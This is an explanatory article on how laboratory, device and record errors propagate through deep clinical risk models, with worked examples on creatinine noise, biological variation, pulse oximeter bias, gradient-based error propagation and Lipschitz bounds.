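# How errors in measurements and records change the risk predicted by deep clinical models

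## What a clinical risk model receives, and where its inputs go wrong

A clinical risk model is a computer program that uses the data a hospital has recorded about a patient to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death in hospital or acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). This probability, between 0 and 1, is the patient's predicted risk. Older models add up a few weighted measurements. Deep models use neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of adjustable arithmetic, and can take in dozens of laboratory values and vital signs, raw sensor signals, or a patient's whole electronic record. People and devices produce these inputs, and both make errors. In some networks, a small input error causes a large change in the predicted risk.

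Suppose a nurse draws two tubes of blood from the same patient three minutes apart. The laboratory measures creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, and reports 1.10 mg/dL for the first tube and 1.18 mg/dL for the second. The patient's kidneys have not changed between the draws. A model that predicts kidney injury within 48 hours gives a risk of 19% from the first result and 21% from the second. If the hospital has set its alarm at 20%, only the second result triggers it.

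These figures are illustrative, but the problem also occurs in practice. Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Everything is Varied* that a model may classify a healthy person as healthy on one set of laboratory values and as ill on slightly different values that fit that person's normal variation just as well. They also cite a 1997 report in which computer readings of electrocardiograms taken one minute apart differed grossly in 4 of 10 cases.

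### From the inputs to a risk

The three networks in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), for example, take 51 inputs: age, sex, body-mass index, six vital signs and 42 laboratory values. Two of the networks process each measurement as a triplet of variable, time and value. The third uses an hourly grid, with zeros where there is no measurement, and a second grid that marks which values were actually measured. The time of a blood test is therefore also an input, and in the grid version so is the absence of a test.

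Other developers are even less selective about inputs. The networks in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* took in the entire raw records of 216,221 patients, including clinical notes, and nobody harmonised the data between the two hospital systems first. This approach saves a great deal of labour, but it probably makes it less likely that someone will notice a bad variable.

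In a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the last step is usually the same whatever the input format. The network boils everything down to one number, the logit, and converts it to a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), or the other way round, logit = ln(risk / (1 − risk))

A logit of 0 is a risk of 50%. Evidence adds up on the logit scale, so it is the natural scale for measuring an error's effect. In the example above, the first tube gives a logit of −1.45 (19.0%) and the second −1.30 (21.4%). The same shift of 0.15 would raise a patient's risk from 2% to 2.3%, a change no one would notice.

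Sensitivity to input is how much the output changes per unit change in an input, here 0.15 logits for 0.08 mg/dL, or about 1.9 logits per mg/dL. (Medical papers also use "sensitivity" for the true positive rate, the share of patients with the outcome whom a test identifies.) In a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum put through the formula above, sensitivity to a given input is the same for every patient on the logit scale. In a deep network, it can depend on all the patient's other values, and a developer cannot determine it just by looking at the weights.

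The decision threshold is the predicted risk above which the system alerts or recommends action, 20% in the example. The re-measurement flip rate is the probability that a patient's recommendation would change if someone measured the inputs again. It depends on how noisy the inputs are, how sensitive the prediction is to them, and how close the patient's predicted risk was to the threshold.

Papers on risk models mostly report the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The best of Lee and colleagues' networks reached 0.950 at the development hospital when it predicted from data up to 48 hours before the injury. AUROC depends only on the order of the patients, so halving every predicted risk would not change it.

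Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clinic that offers a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overestimates risk, the clinic performs many unnecessary biopsies, however well the model ranks the patients.

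The kidney models show that a network with a high AUROC can still raise many false alerts. In a simulation of continuous monitoring with the threshold at 0.5, the network with the highest AUROC raised an alert for more than 98.6% of the patients who never developed kidney injury. A network with a lower AUROC did so for 7.1% to 7.6%. A good AUROC is therefore also weak evidence that a model tolerates input error, because noise can push many patients across a threshold while barely changing the overall ranking.

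### Where the errors get in

A clinical risk model is supposed to use the true value of each quantity, but it receives the recorded value. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 40 problems that can arise as data move from the bedside through the hospital's databases to the table a researcher gives the model.

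**Sample handling** can affect a result before anything is measured. The result depends on how staff collected, stored and transported the tube, and also on whether the patient had fasted or exercised. *European survey on preanalytical sample handling* reports that the most frequent problem at this stage is haemolysis, the rupture of red blood cells, mostly caused by incorrect handling outside the laboratory. White cells and platelets can burst too. Potassium leaks from the burst cells into the sample, so a patient with normal potassium can get a high reading. *Evaluation of pre-analytical errors using six sigma metrics* found that 85.5% of all laboratory errors in one Indian hospital arose before analysis and 13% during it. These figures cover only outright mistakes, which affected under 1% of the work there, and exclude the ordinary scatter in the analyser that affects every result.

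**The analyser or sensor** adds random variation, so one instrument can give different results for the same sample at close intervals (Gounden and Moodley, 2025, *What's in a number*). Two instruments can also disagree consistently. At the bedside, a temperature probe in a bladder catheter that has slipped may show 32 °C for a while, which is believable for a patient whom staff are deliberately cooling but for almost no one else.

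**The patient's** own values vary as well. Most substances in the blood fluctuate around a set point that differs from person to person, and some follow a daily, monthly or seasonal rhythm. Waiting longer between samples does not necessarily increase the spread by much. In *The external validity of machine learning-based prediction scores from hematological parameters*, the variation in blood-cell counts over days differed only marginally from the variation over weeks in most cases.

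For a risk model, whether this last kind of variation counts as an error depends on the outcome being predicted. Campagner and colleagues explicitly say that it is not an error, and for the laboratory they are right, since the analyser may have measured the momentary level perfectly. But someone's chance of a stroke in the next ten years depends on their usual blood pressure, so a reading taken just after they climbed the stairs is a noisy estimate of the value that matters. The chance of a dangerous heart rhythm in the next hour depends on the potassium in the blood now, so the momentary value is the true value. Kidney injury involves both kinds of change. The daily variation of creatinine around its usual level is noise, while a sustained rise is what the model should detect, and a single reading may not be enough to tell them apart.

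Errors in **the record** take many forms. *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance*, which used primary-care data from Alberta, reports women's weights from 1.8 to 477 kg, probably because people mistyped 100 as 10 or entered a height in metres in the weight field. Confusing units causes larger errors, because the number for a blood glucose in mg/dL is about 18 times the number in mmol/L. Albu and colleagues warn that the unit stored next to an old result may not be the one the hospital used at the time. Laboratories report a result such as ">7650" when a value exceeds what the test can measure. When a program converts the column to numbers, the model may receive a missing value in place of this very high one.

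The usual defence is to delete values outside a plausible range and treat them as missing. This removes a woman's recorded weight of 1.8 kg, but not the many wrong values that look reasonable. *Optimization of the Electronic Health Record for Research* still found about 5% of weights wrong on chart review after an algorithm had removed the implausible ones. *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences* covers 4.4 million sets of vital signs from Oxford hospitals. Staff had probably entered 36.0 °C in place of the true temperature in 11.3% of measurements, and they had rounded about 2% of blood pressures and heart rates to the nearest ten.

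Recorded times can also be wrong. Bradley, Barbosa and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Humans in Data Gathering*, placed observers in the operating rooms of a children's hospital and compared 1,217 events with the record. In 17% of them, the recorded time was more than a minute off. The figure was 1.3% when the nurse charted at once and 38% after a delay of more than 20 minutes. An error of a minute hardly matters to a model that works on an hourly grid, but larger errors would. Albu and colleagues describe a nurse who does a task at 09:12 and enters it at 11:31, while the software stamps it 08:00. In *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, a nurse describes ticking off a whole morning's patient-education items at noon. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases* cites recent research showing that the sequence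 and timing of measurements carry information about the patient beyond the values themselves, so errors like these deprive a model of information.

Hospitals assign diagnosis codes mainly for billing, usually after discharge, and coders leave some out. In 6.3% of the heart-failure visit records studied in *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data*, the patient was marked as having no history of atrial fibrillation although an earlier record contained the diagnosis. The same contradiction occurred for high blood pressure in 12.1% of visit records. Implausible combinations of height and weight, which a simple filter would catch, appeared in only 0.13% of the same visits.

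### Random and systematic error

Input noise is the random part of the difference between recorded and true value. A systematic error has the same direction each time.

General practitioners' breath counts illustrate random error. In *The accuracy and feasibility of respiratory rate measurements*, their counts differed from a reference by only 0.27 breaths per minute on average, but the interval around that average ran from −5.7 to 6.3, so a single count could be much too high or too low. To illustrate systematic error, suppose the analyser in the opening example reads creatinine 0.1 mg/dL too high for both tubes. The two results may agree closely and both be wrong, so repeating a measurement on the same machine reveals random error but not systematic error.

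Removing a systematic error from a model's inputs can make its predictions worse. Training fits the model to the relation between *recorded* values and outcomes, so a constant error in the training data becomes part of the relation the model learns. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a hospital may get worse predictions if it measures the inputs more carefully than the development hospital did.

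### Label noise, retraining and attacks

Three other things can make a prediction wrong or unstable, and robustness research often discusses them together with input noise. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025), which covers 274 publications, treats them separately.

Label noise is error in the outcome. To train a model, developers need to know which past patients had the disease, and often nobody knows for certain. Van Calster and colleagues cite an example in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all seven agreed on 52. Wrong labels distort the model during training and its scores during testing, but they do not make a finished model's prediction change from one blood sample to the next. In kidney injury, the same laboratory error may affect both the input and the label, because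 the definition of the injury relies on creatinine, which is also an input. Lee and colleagues take the lowest creatinine of the preceding 48 hours as the patient's baseline, so one reading that is low by chance can make a later normal value look like a rise.

Randomness in training comes from the network's random starting values and the random order in which it processes the data. Training it twice on the same patients produces two somewhat different models, which may predict different risks for a patient whose inputs have not changed. The retraining flip rate is how often retraining changes the recommendation. *Minimum standards for evaluating machine-learned models of high-dimensional data* also separates this "model variation" from the variation between replicate samples. Lee and colleagues set the random seed, which initializes the random number generator, to 1004 in all their experiments.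 This helps others repeat the work, but it doesn't show how much another seed would have changed individual patients' predicted risks.

In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters the input to change the model's output, for instance by swapping words in a clinical note. An attacker can search for the most damaging alteration, whereas ordinary errors, such as those from a haemolysed blood sample, aren't chosen for their effect on the model. A network may therefore fail badly under attack and still cope with ordinary measurement error, so results on attacks are a poor guide to the re-measurement flip rate.

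Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain, given the inputs as measured, however much training data of the same kind a developer added. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more suitable training data would reduce it. The variability of a single creatinine reading contributes to aleatoric uncertainty. Campagner and colleagues therefore expect adding patients to help only marginally against such variation, unless the study measures each patient several times.

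## Estimating how large the input error is

To work out how far noise in creatinine measurements moves a predicted risk, a developer first needs to know how large that noise is. Laboratory scientists have measured it for decades, mostly so that doctors can tell a real change between two results from chance variation. Developers can use both their method and their numbers.

### Measuring the same people repeatedly

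The method is to take blood from the same people at several times and analyse every sample at least twice. Two results from one tube can differ only because of the analysis, so the spread within these pairs gives the analytical variation. The spread of all of one person's results also contains the biological variation, the movement of the substance around that person's usual level. Coskun (2025), in *Are Your Laboratory Data Reproducible*, sets out the steps for one person:

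1. Take samples at the same time of day and at regular intervals, for instance weekly.
2. Measure each sample in duplicate.
3. Calculate the analytical standard deviation (SD) from the duplicates, and the total SD and the mean from all the results.
4. Subtract the variances, which are the squared SDs: biological SD = √(total SD² − analytical SD²).

For step 3, *Evaluation of method performance for oxidative stress biomarkers in urine* gives the usual formula for analytical variance, Σd²/2n, where d is the difference within a pair and n is the number of pairs.

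Laboratories mostly divide the SD by the mean and call the result the coefficient of variation, or CV. The two parts combine as

total CV = √(analytical CV² + biological CV²)

Because the analytical and biological CVs are squared before they are added, the larger one accounts for most of the total. Coskun calculates that if the analytical CV is half the biological CV, the total CV is only 12% larger than the biological CV alone.

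Campagner and colleagues work through a small invented example with white-cell counts, in billions of cells per litre. Two patients each give blood three times, and the laboratory counts each sample twice. In the preprint's table, the first patient's pairs are 9.92 and 13.59, 11.83 and 12.45, and 11.52 and 4.64. The 4.64 is almost certainly a misprint for 14.64, because only 14.64 produces the patient's reported mean of 12.33 and SD of 1.51. The calculations below use 14.64.

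Dividing the two patients' average SDs by their mean count of 9.51 gives a total CV of 0.14, an analytical CV of 0.08 and a biological CV of 0.10. Campagner and colleagues multiply a new patient's count of 10.82 by the unrounded total CV of 0.135 to get an assumed SD of 1.46. This patient's usual count could plausibly be between about 8 and 13.7.

The three CVs do not quite fit the formula, since 0.08 and 0.10 combine to 0.13. The preprint averages the patients' SDs, but only variances add exactly. Its method also underestimates the spread within pairs. With the Σd²/2n formula, the first patient's analytical SD is 1.98 instead of 1.23. That is more than the total SD, so the subtraction leaves a negative biological variance, which is impossible. Three samples from one person are too few for this calculation. For *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood*,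 Sufrate-Vergara, Moreno-Parro and colleagues (2026) took weekly samples for 12 weeks from 26 healthy people and from 18 patients on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood in place of failed kidneys.

Real cell counters are also much better than the one in the example. Campagner and colleagues use an analytical CV of 1.9% in their own experiments. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of within-subject and between-subject biological variation estimates* (Coskun, Braga and colleagues, 2020) gives a biological CV of 10.0% for healthy adults. The combined CV is 10.2%, or an SD of 1.1 for the patient with a count of 10.82.

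Replicates should be measured under the same conditions as the model's inputs. In *The EuBIVAS Project*, a European study, the laboratory measured each person's creatinine samples in duplicate in a single run, and the analytical CV was 1.1% for one of the assays. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* reports a CV of 2.5% from the internal quality control of a working laboratory. Part of the gap may come from the assay, but a working laboratory also changes reagents, staff and instruments over the months in which a model's inputs are measured. If the inputs come from several hospitals, the estimate should also include the differences between laboratories.

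The choice of analytical CV greatly changes how often we would expect a difference as large as the one between the two tubes in the opening example, 1.10 and 1.18 mg/dL. With a CV of 2.5%, about one pair in 20 taken minutes apart would differ by at least that much. With a CV of 1.1%, practically none would. If the samples came from different days, we would also have to include biological variation, for which the same laboratory uses a CV of 4.7%. About one pair in three would then differ by at least that much in a person with stable kidney function.

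### Estimates without replicates

Most developers have a table of old records and no duplicate measurements. They can start by asking the laboratory how uncertain its results are. Gounden and Moodley point out that an accredited laboratory must determine the uncertainty of each quantitative test and supply it on request. The laboratory may quote an "expanded" uncertainty, which is about twice the long-term SD, so a developer who mistakes it for the SD will assume noise about twice as large as it is. The laboratory's figure also leaves out biological variation.

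The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM) keeps a database of biological variation estimates. According to *Physiological Rhythms and Biological Variation of Biomolecules*, it covers more than 200 substances, with CVs from 0.5% for sodium to 135% for adrenaline. The values change as new studies appear. An older database gave 5.9% for creatinine, which Jonker, Aslan and colleagues (2020) lowered to 4.5% in *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation estimates for kidney related analytes*. The estimates in the EFLM Biological Variation Database's *Meta Analysis for Creatinine* range from 4.1% to 4.5%. Jonker and colleagues gave only three of the 61 papers they appraised the top grade for quality, so the evidence for less common tests is probably weaker.

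The interval between the samples used to estimate the error should match how often the model updates. Jonker and colleagues found no clear effect of the interval on variation in creatinine, but urea varied more over longer intervals. Two studies that sampled within a single day found urea variation of 4.8% and 7.5%, compared with 13.9% for samples taken days to weeks apart. Using 13.9% would add far too much noise to urea in an intensive care model that updates every hour.

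Official performance limits are easy to find, but they are not SDs and are easily misused as such. Regulators use them to score laboratories, as the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) explains. Under the US rules in the American Proficiency Institute's *CLIA Regulated Analytes* (2026), a laboratory's creatinine result may deviate from the target by 0.2 mg/dL or 10%, whichever is greater. At a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, the limit is therefore 20%, eight times the 2.5% that the working laboratory measured. The same rules allow potassium to deviate by 0.3 mmol/L. For white cells the limit is 10%, down from 15%, according to Westgard QC's *2019 CLIA requirements*.

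Routine care sometimes produces replicate measurements. *Evaluation of a point‐of‐care serum creatinine measurement device* uses 1,404 pairs of creatinine results from children with heart disease, each pair made up of one result from a blood gas analyser and one from the central laboratory, typically 25 minutes apart. The middle 95% of the differences ran from −0.137 to 0.178 mg/dL. That implies an SD of 0.08 mg/dL for the difference and, if both analysers were equally noisy, just under 0.06 mg/dL for each. This method needs no extra tests, but staff often repeat a test because the first result looked odd, so pairs from routine records can exaggerate the noise.

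Comparing measurements from two instruments can also reveal disagreement that repeating the measurement on one instrument would miss. *Agreement between venous blood gas and serum biochemistry measurements* reports this for potassium in children with gastroenteritis, using the intraclass correlation. This estimates the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in recorded values that comes from true differences between patients. Among three consecutive measurements on the same analyser, the intraclass correlation was 0.81 on one analyser and 0.83 on the other, but between the two analysers it was only 0.46.

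The reliability ratio depends on the patients as well as the error. Calculated from the figures of Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues, the ratio for a single potassium result is about 0.25 in healthy people and 0.55 in haemodialysis patients. It is higher in the dialysis group, even though each patient's potassium fluctuates more, because potassium differs much more between patients.

### Bedside devices

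Lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen and is often measured with a bedside meter. *Capillary and venous lactate measurements with a handheld device* compares one such meter with a blood gas analyser in 160 emergency patients. On capillary blood, the meter read 0.7 mmol/L too high on average, and 95% of the differences lay between −0.9 and +2.5 mmol/L. The analyser put 128 patients at or below 2 mmol/L, while the meter put only 68 in that range. Subtracting 0.7 from every reading would remove the systematic error and leave random error with an SD of almost 0.9 mmol/L. The two errors need separate estimates because they have different effects. In the simulations in *Impact of analytical imprecision and bias on patient classification* (Loh, Markus and Lim, 2024), random error mattered less as the systematic error grew.

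The international standard for automatic blood pressure cuffs, ISO 81060-2, allows a mean error of up to 5 mmHg, with an SD of up to 8 mmHg, compared with readings by trained observers. These limits cover the device under test conditions. Using a cuff of the wrong size adds further error.

A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted a root-mean-square error of up to 3 percentage points for finger clips, so even without any systematic error, about one reading in three could be more than 3 points off. Oximeters also have a systematic error that depends on skin colour. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) reports that when oximeters read 92% to 96%, which seems acceptable, the true saturation in arterial blood was below 88%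 in 11.7% of measurements in Black patients and 3.6% in White patients. In January 2025, the FDA proposed in a draft guidance that manufacturers test oximeters on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones, up from the previous minimum of ten people.

During training, a model can learn to correct for a constant error, but not for one that differs between groups of patients, unless it also has information about the group. Modelling the error as Gaussian noise centred on zero would leave out these group differences.

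The table gathers these sizes. The last column combines the two parts where both are available.

| Input | Analytical or device error | Biological variation | SD at a typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 2.5% (*Moving percentage of failed delta checks*) | 4.5% (Jonker and colleagues) | 0.05 mg/dL at 1.0 mg/dL |
| Potassium, healthy people | 3.6% (Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues) | 4.0% (same study) | 0.23 mmol/L at 4.3 mmol/L |
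| Potassium, haemodialysis patients | 3.3% (same study) | 6.8% (same study) | 0.36 mmol/L at 4.8 mmol/L |
| White cells | 1.9% (Campagner and colleagues) | 10.0% (Coskun and colleagues) | 0.7 at 6.6 billion per litre |
| Lactate, handheld meter | +0.7 mmol/L on average, SD 0.9 (*Capillary and venous lactate measurements*) | not included | 0.9 mmol/L after correction |
| Blood pressure, automatic cuff | mean error up to 5 mmHg, SD up to 8 (ISO 81060-2) | not included | up to 8 mmHg |
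| Oxygen saturation, finger clip | root-mean-square error up to 3 points (FDA) | not included | up to 3 points, plus the skin-tone error |

The two potassium rows are for whole blood on a blood gas analyser. In serum or plasma, the healthy biological CV is lower.

### Errors in the record

Typing mistakes and wrong units cause large errors in a few values. A single SD cannot describe both these and the small errors discussed so far, which affect every value.

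In the white-cell example, misprinting 14.64 as 4.64 lowers the first patient's mean from 12.33 to 10.66 and raises the total SD from 1.51 to 2.91. That SD would make all of this patient's counts seem almost twice as noisy as they are, when five were recorded correctly and one is wrong by ten. A range check would not catch the misprint, because 4.64 is a normal white-cell count.

Unit errors are a more extreme case. If 1% of glucose values of 99 mg/dL reach the model in mmol/L, as 5.5, this alone adds an SD of about 9 mg/dL, more than the roughly 5 mg/dL from analytical and biological variation in a healthy person. But a Gaussian with the combined SD would practically never produce a 5.5, and it would add extra noise to the 99% of values that have no unit error. A mixture describes the error better, with a small probability that a value gets a specific kind of error and ordinary noise otherwise.

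Error probabilities have to come from audits, and the published values vary widely by field. In the Oxford vital signs, temperature entries of 36.0 °C that were probably false were several times as common as rounded blood pressures. The false temperatures also do more harm, because they would completely hide a fever of 38.5 °C, whereas rounding to the nearest ten changes a blood pressure by at most 5 mmHg.

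Diagnosis codes need their own treatment, because the only possible error in a yes-or-no entry is recording the opposite value. To simulate missing histories of atrial fibrillation in heart-failure records, we need the share of patients with that history whose records omit it. The published rate must be lower than this, because it is a share of all visits, including those of patients who never had atrial fibrillation.

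A hospital can estimate its own error rates by comparing a random sample of entries with the original charts or device logs. The sample needs to be large if errors are rare, because finding no mistakes in 300 entries is compatible with an error rate of 1%.

### Gaussian, independent and the same for everyone

Simulations of input noise tend to make three convenient assumptions: errors are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve), errors in different variables are independent, and published values from healthy people also apply to sick patients.

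The Gaussian assumption is harmless for creatinine, which has a small CV, but for adrenaline, whose CV is 135%, it would produce a negative concentration in 23% of draws. Coskun notes that most laboratory data are skewed, and gives formulas for treating the logarithm of the value as Gaussian, with an SD of √ln(CV² + 1). For C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation with a biological CV of 33.7%, assuming the value itself is Gaussian puts 95% of results between 34% and 166% of the person's usual level, while assuming its logarithm is Gaussian gives a range of 53% to 190%.

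The estimate also depends on how outliers are handled. Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues analysed their dialysis patients' potassium in two ways. One method first deleted 4.9% of the results as outliers and gave a biological CV of 9.6%. The other kept every result, allowed for extreme values, and gave 6.8%. The 95% intervals of the two estimates do not overlap, so even a careful study leaves real doubt about the size of the noise. Such a study also probably misses some of the noise on an ordinary ward, because its staff took great care to handle every sample alike.

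The assumption that errors are independent fails most visibly for variables that share a total. Laboratories report five types of white cell as percentages that add up to 100. Campagner and colleagues add noise to each percentage separately, a common simplification because published tables list variables one at a time. For an uninfected patient with the average percentages in their data, this noise gives the total a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. About a third of such simulated samples would add up to less than 89% or more than 111%, which no laboratory would report. A network's output may change sharply on these inputs, and its developer would then blame measurement error for a fault of the simulation. Independent noise can also miss errors that do occur. Burst blood cells, for example, raise potassium and several enzymes together, a pattern that independent noise will almost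 never produce.

The potassium rows in the table show a biological CV of 6.8% in sick patients, compared with 4.0% in healthy people. Jonker and colleagues also cite higher creatinine variation after kidney transplants and heart attacks, though it is unclear whether those patients were stable. Even among dialysis patients, a single figure is doubtful, because their individual potassium CVs differed far more than they would in a uniform group.

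Biological variation can also be lower in patients than in healthy people. For COVID-19 patients, Campagner and colleagues use a biological CV of 3.3% for white cells and 2.2% for creatinine, against 11.1% and 4.4% in healthy people. The figures come from different studies, so the infection may not explain the difference. One entry looks like another mistake: the liver enzyme AST has a CV of 0.52 (52%) in the infected patients, ten times the 0.051 (5.1%) of the closely related ALT. If the decimal point is in the wrong place, a simulation that uses this figure adds ten times too much noise to AST.

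Input error is harder to estimate in very sick patients because a replicate study requires people whose levels are steady. Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues excluded volunteers whose potassium or chloride drifted upwards, but in intensive care almost everyone's levels drift. Disease causes part of the variation in such a patient's creatinine over a week, so that variation overstates the noise. Pairs of samples taken minutes apart avoid most of this problem but miss the slower fluctuations. Where neither source is satisfactory, testing the model over a range of noise levels, such as biological CVs from 4% to 10% for potassium, is safer than relying on one number.

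## Working out how far an error moves the predicted risk

Once a developer knows how noisy an input is, the simplest way to estimate the effect on the prediction is to multiply the noise by the model's slope, which is its sensitivity to input on the logit scale. If the slope is b and the recorded value is off by e, the logit is off by about b × e. For errors with a standard deviation of σ, this gives the first-order rule:

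SD of the logit ≈ |b| × σ

In the creatinine example, a slope of 1.9 logits per mg/dL and noise of 0.05 mg/dL give an SD of about 0.1 logits.

Inputs have different units, so it helps to divide each one by its SD among the patients. One "standard unit" is then one SD of that input. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, scale their noise this way for small networks, including one that detects heart disease.

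In one example, a patient's true values give a predicted risk of 18%, and the hospital sets its alarm at 20%. One input has noise with an SD of 0.25 standard units, and the other inputs are exact. A risk of 18% is a logit of −1.52 and a risk of 20% is a logit of −1.39, so an error that adds 0.13 to the logit triggers the alarm. The table compares a model with a shallow slope and one with a steep slope.

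| | Slope 0.8 | Slope 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SD of the logit | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 95% range of the predicted risk | 13% to 25% | 5% to 49% |
| Chance of crossing the threshold | 26% | 43% |

For the shallow model, 95% of the logits lie within 1.96 × 0.20 of −1.52, which corresponds to risks between 13% and 25%. The threshold is 0.13/0.20 = 0.65 SDs above −1.52, so a Gaussian error pushes the logit past it 26% of the time.

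We should calculate the range in logits and convert it to a risk at the end. If we multiplied the noise by the slope of the risk itself, the steep model's range would run from −4% to 40%, but a risk can't be negative.

The chance of crossing can't go above 50% for this patient, however steep the model is. Steepness matters much more for patients further from the threshold. At a true risk of 10%, the shallow model would raise a false alert about once in 40,000 measurements, and the steep one about once in seven.

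These chances assume that the 18% comes from the true value. In practice it comes from a recorded value, which has an error of its own, and the difference between two measurements has an SD √2 times as large as that of one. If the patient's first measurement gave 18%, the chance that a second one triggers the alert is roughly 32% with the shallow model and 45% with the steep one. This is the patient's re-measurement flip rate. (It is rough because an unusually high or low reading tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.)

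The effect of a systematic error is easier to calculate because it always moves the logit by the same amount, the slope times the error. If the input always reads 0.25 standard units too high, this patient's predicted risk becomes 21% in the shallow model and 32% in the steep one.

### Errors in several inputs

With several noisy inputs, the rule becomes

SD of the logit ≈ √(gᵀ Σ g)

Here g is the gradient, which lists the model's slope for each input at this patient's values. The software that trains a network can also calculate this gradient. Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Its diagonal holds the variance of each input's error, and the other entries measure how pairs of errors vary together. If the errors are independent, the formula reduces to √(g₁²σ₁² + g₂²σ₂² + …).

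Suppose the error in potassium alone gives the logit an SD of 0.20, and the error in a liver enzyme alone gives it an SD of 0.15. If the errors are independent, the combined SD is 0.25. If they have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because burst blood cells raise both values, the combined SD is 0.30 when the logit's slopes for the two values have the same sign and 0.18 when they have opposite signs. Assuming independence can therefore make a model look either too stable or too unstable.

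Campagner and colleagues use a matrix like this to represent each patient as a cloud of possible values, which may lie on both sides of the decision boundary. Their formula for the diagonal entries multiplies the coefficient of variation (CV, the SD divided by the mean) by the patient's value. This gives an SD, but the diagonal entries of a covariance matrix are variances, so the product should be squared. This is probably a notation error. If we used the formula as written for a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL and a CV of 5%, the simulated noise would have an SD of 0.22 mg/dL instead of 0.05.

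The first-order rule also assumes that the slope stays the same over the range of likely errors, which may not be true in a network. A quick check is to move the input up and down by one noise SD, run the model each time and compare the changes in the logit with those the rule predicts. Yes-or-no inputs such as diagnosis codes have no small error to multiply by a slope, so the only sensible method is to run the model with both values.

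### The Lipschitz constant

The gradient applies to only one patient. A developer who wants a limit that holds for every patient can use the Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest number C such that an input error of total size r never changes the output by more than C × r, where the total size is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all inputs. For a smooth function, C is the length of the gradient at the steepest point.

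With C = 0.25 for the logit, our patient's recorded values would have to be wrong by at least 0.13/0.25 = 0.52 standard units, about twice the noise SD, to move the predicted risk across the threshold. With C = 3, the guarantee covers only errors below 0.04 standard units, which is almost useless at this level of noise.

In a logistic regression, C is the length of the weight vector. In a neural network, computing C exactly is intractable in general, so Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, calculate a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the largest gradient among the training cases, since the function may be steeper elsewhere. For the upper bound, they take the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input and multiply these factors together.

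The upper bound is often far too high. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers, it exceeded the lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a toy problem with two inputs, the lower bound was 136 and the upper bound was 389, while a search over a million points found a steepest slope of 144. The lower bound therefore seems to be the better estimate, but it can't guarantee a limit on how far an error moves the risk, because a developer who checks the gradients of 10,000 patients learns only how the model behaves near those patients.

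Even an exact constant would describe only the steepest point, which may be far from any real patient. If an alert is triggered at a predicted risk of 20%, the slopes for patients with risks between perhaps 10% and 30% are more informative. In the toy problem, though, the steepest slopes were near the boundary between the classes, where errors change decisions.

### Why networks become steep

One cause of a steep slope is fitting individual patients too closely. Suppose two patients differ by 0.1 standard units in one input and are otherwise identical, and only one of them develops kidney injury. If a network predicts 90% for one and 10% for the other, its output has to change by 4.4 logits between them, a slope of 44 logits per standard unit. Input noise creates more such pairs, because it can give similar recorded values to patients whose true values differ. A logistic regression isn't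 flexible enough to fit such a pair unless it has many extra terms.

Training also tends to increase the slope. In Khromov and Singh's experiments on a small benchmark of digit-like signals, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training in a network with 256 units per hidden layer, and 40-fold in one with 65,536. The usual training loss is part of the cause, because a network that already classifies every training case correctly can still reduce this loss by making all its logits more extreme. There must be other causes too, because the slope also grew with a squared-error loss, which doesn't reward extreme outputs in this way.

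*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) likewise links larger gradients of the training loss to a larger Lipschitz bound. In one of its experiments, shrinking these gradients and adding random noise to them lowered the Lipschitz constant, so randomness during training does not necessarily make a network steep. Developers can also penalize the slope.

Depth can also amplify an error. If each of ten layers can stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the whole network could stretch it by a factor of about 58. The actual stretch is usually much smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Multiplying the layers' factors therefore gives a loose upper bound.

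**Derived features**, which developers calculate from the raw measurements, can amplify noise before it reaches the network. Suppose each creatinine reading has noise of 0.05 mg/dL. The difference between two readings then has noise of 0.07 mg/dL. If recorded creatinine levels on a ward have an SD of 0.5 mg/dL and recorded 12-hour changes have an SD of 0.1 mg/dL, the reliability ratio is 0.99 for the level but only 0.5 for the change. Rates can be worse, because converting a two-hour change to a daily rate raises the noise to 0.85 mg/dL per day.

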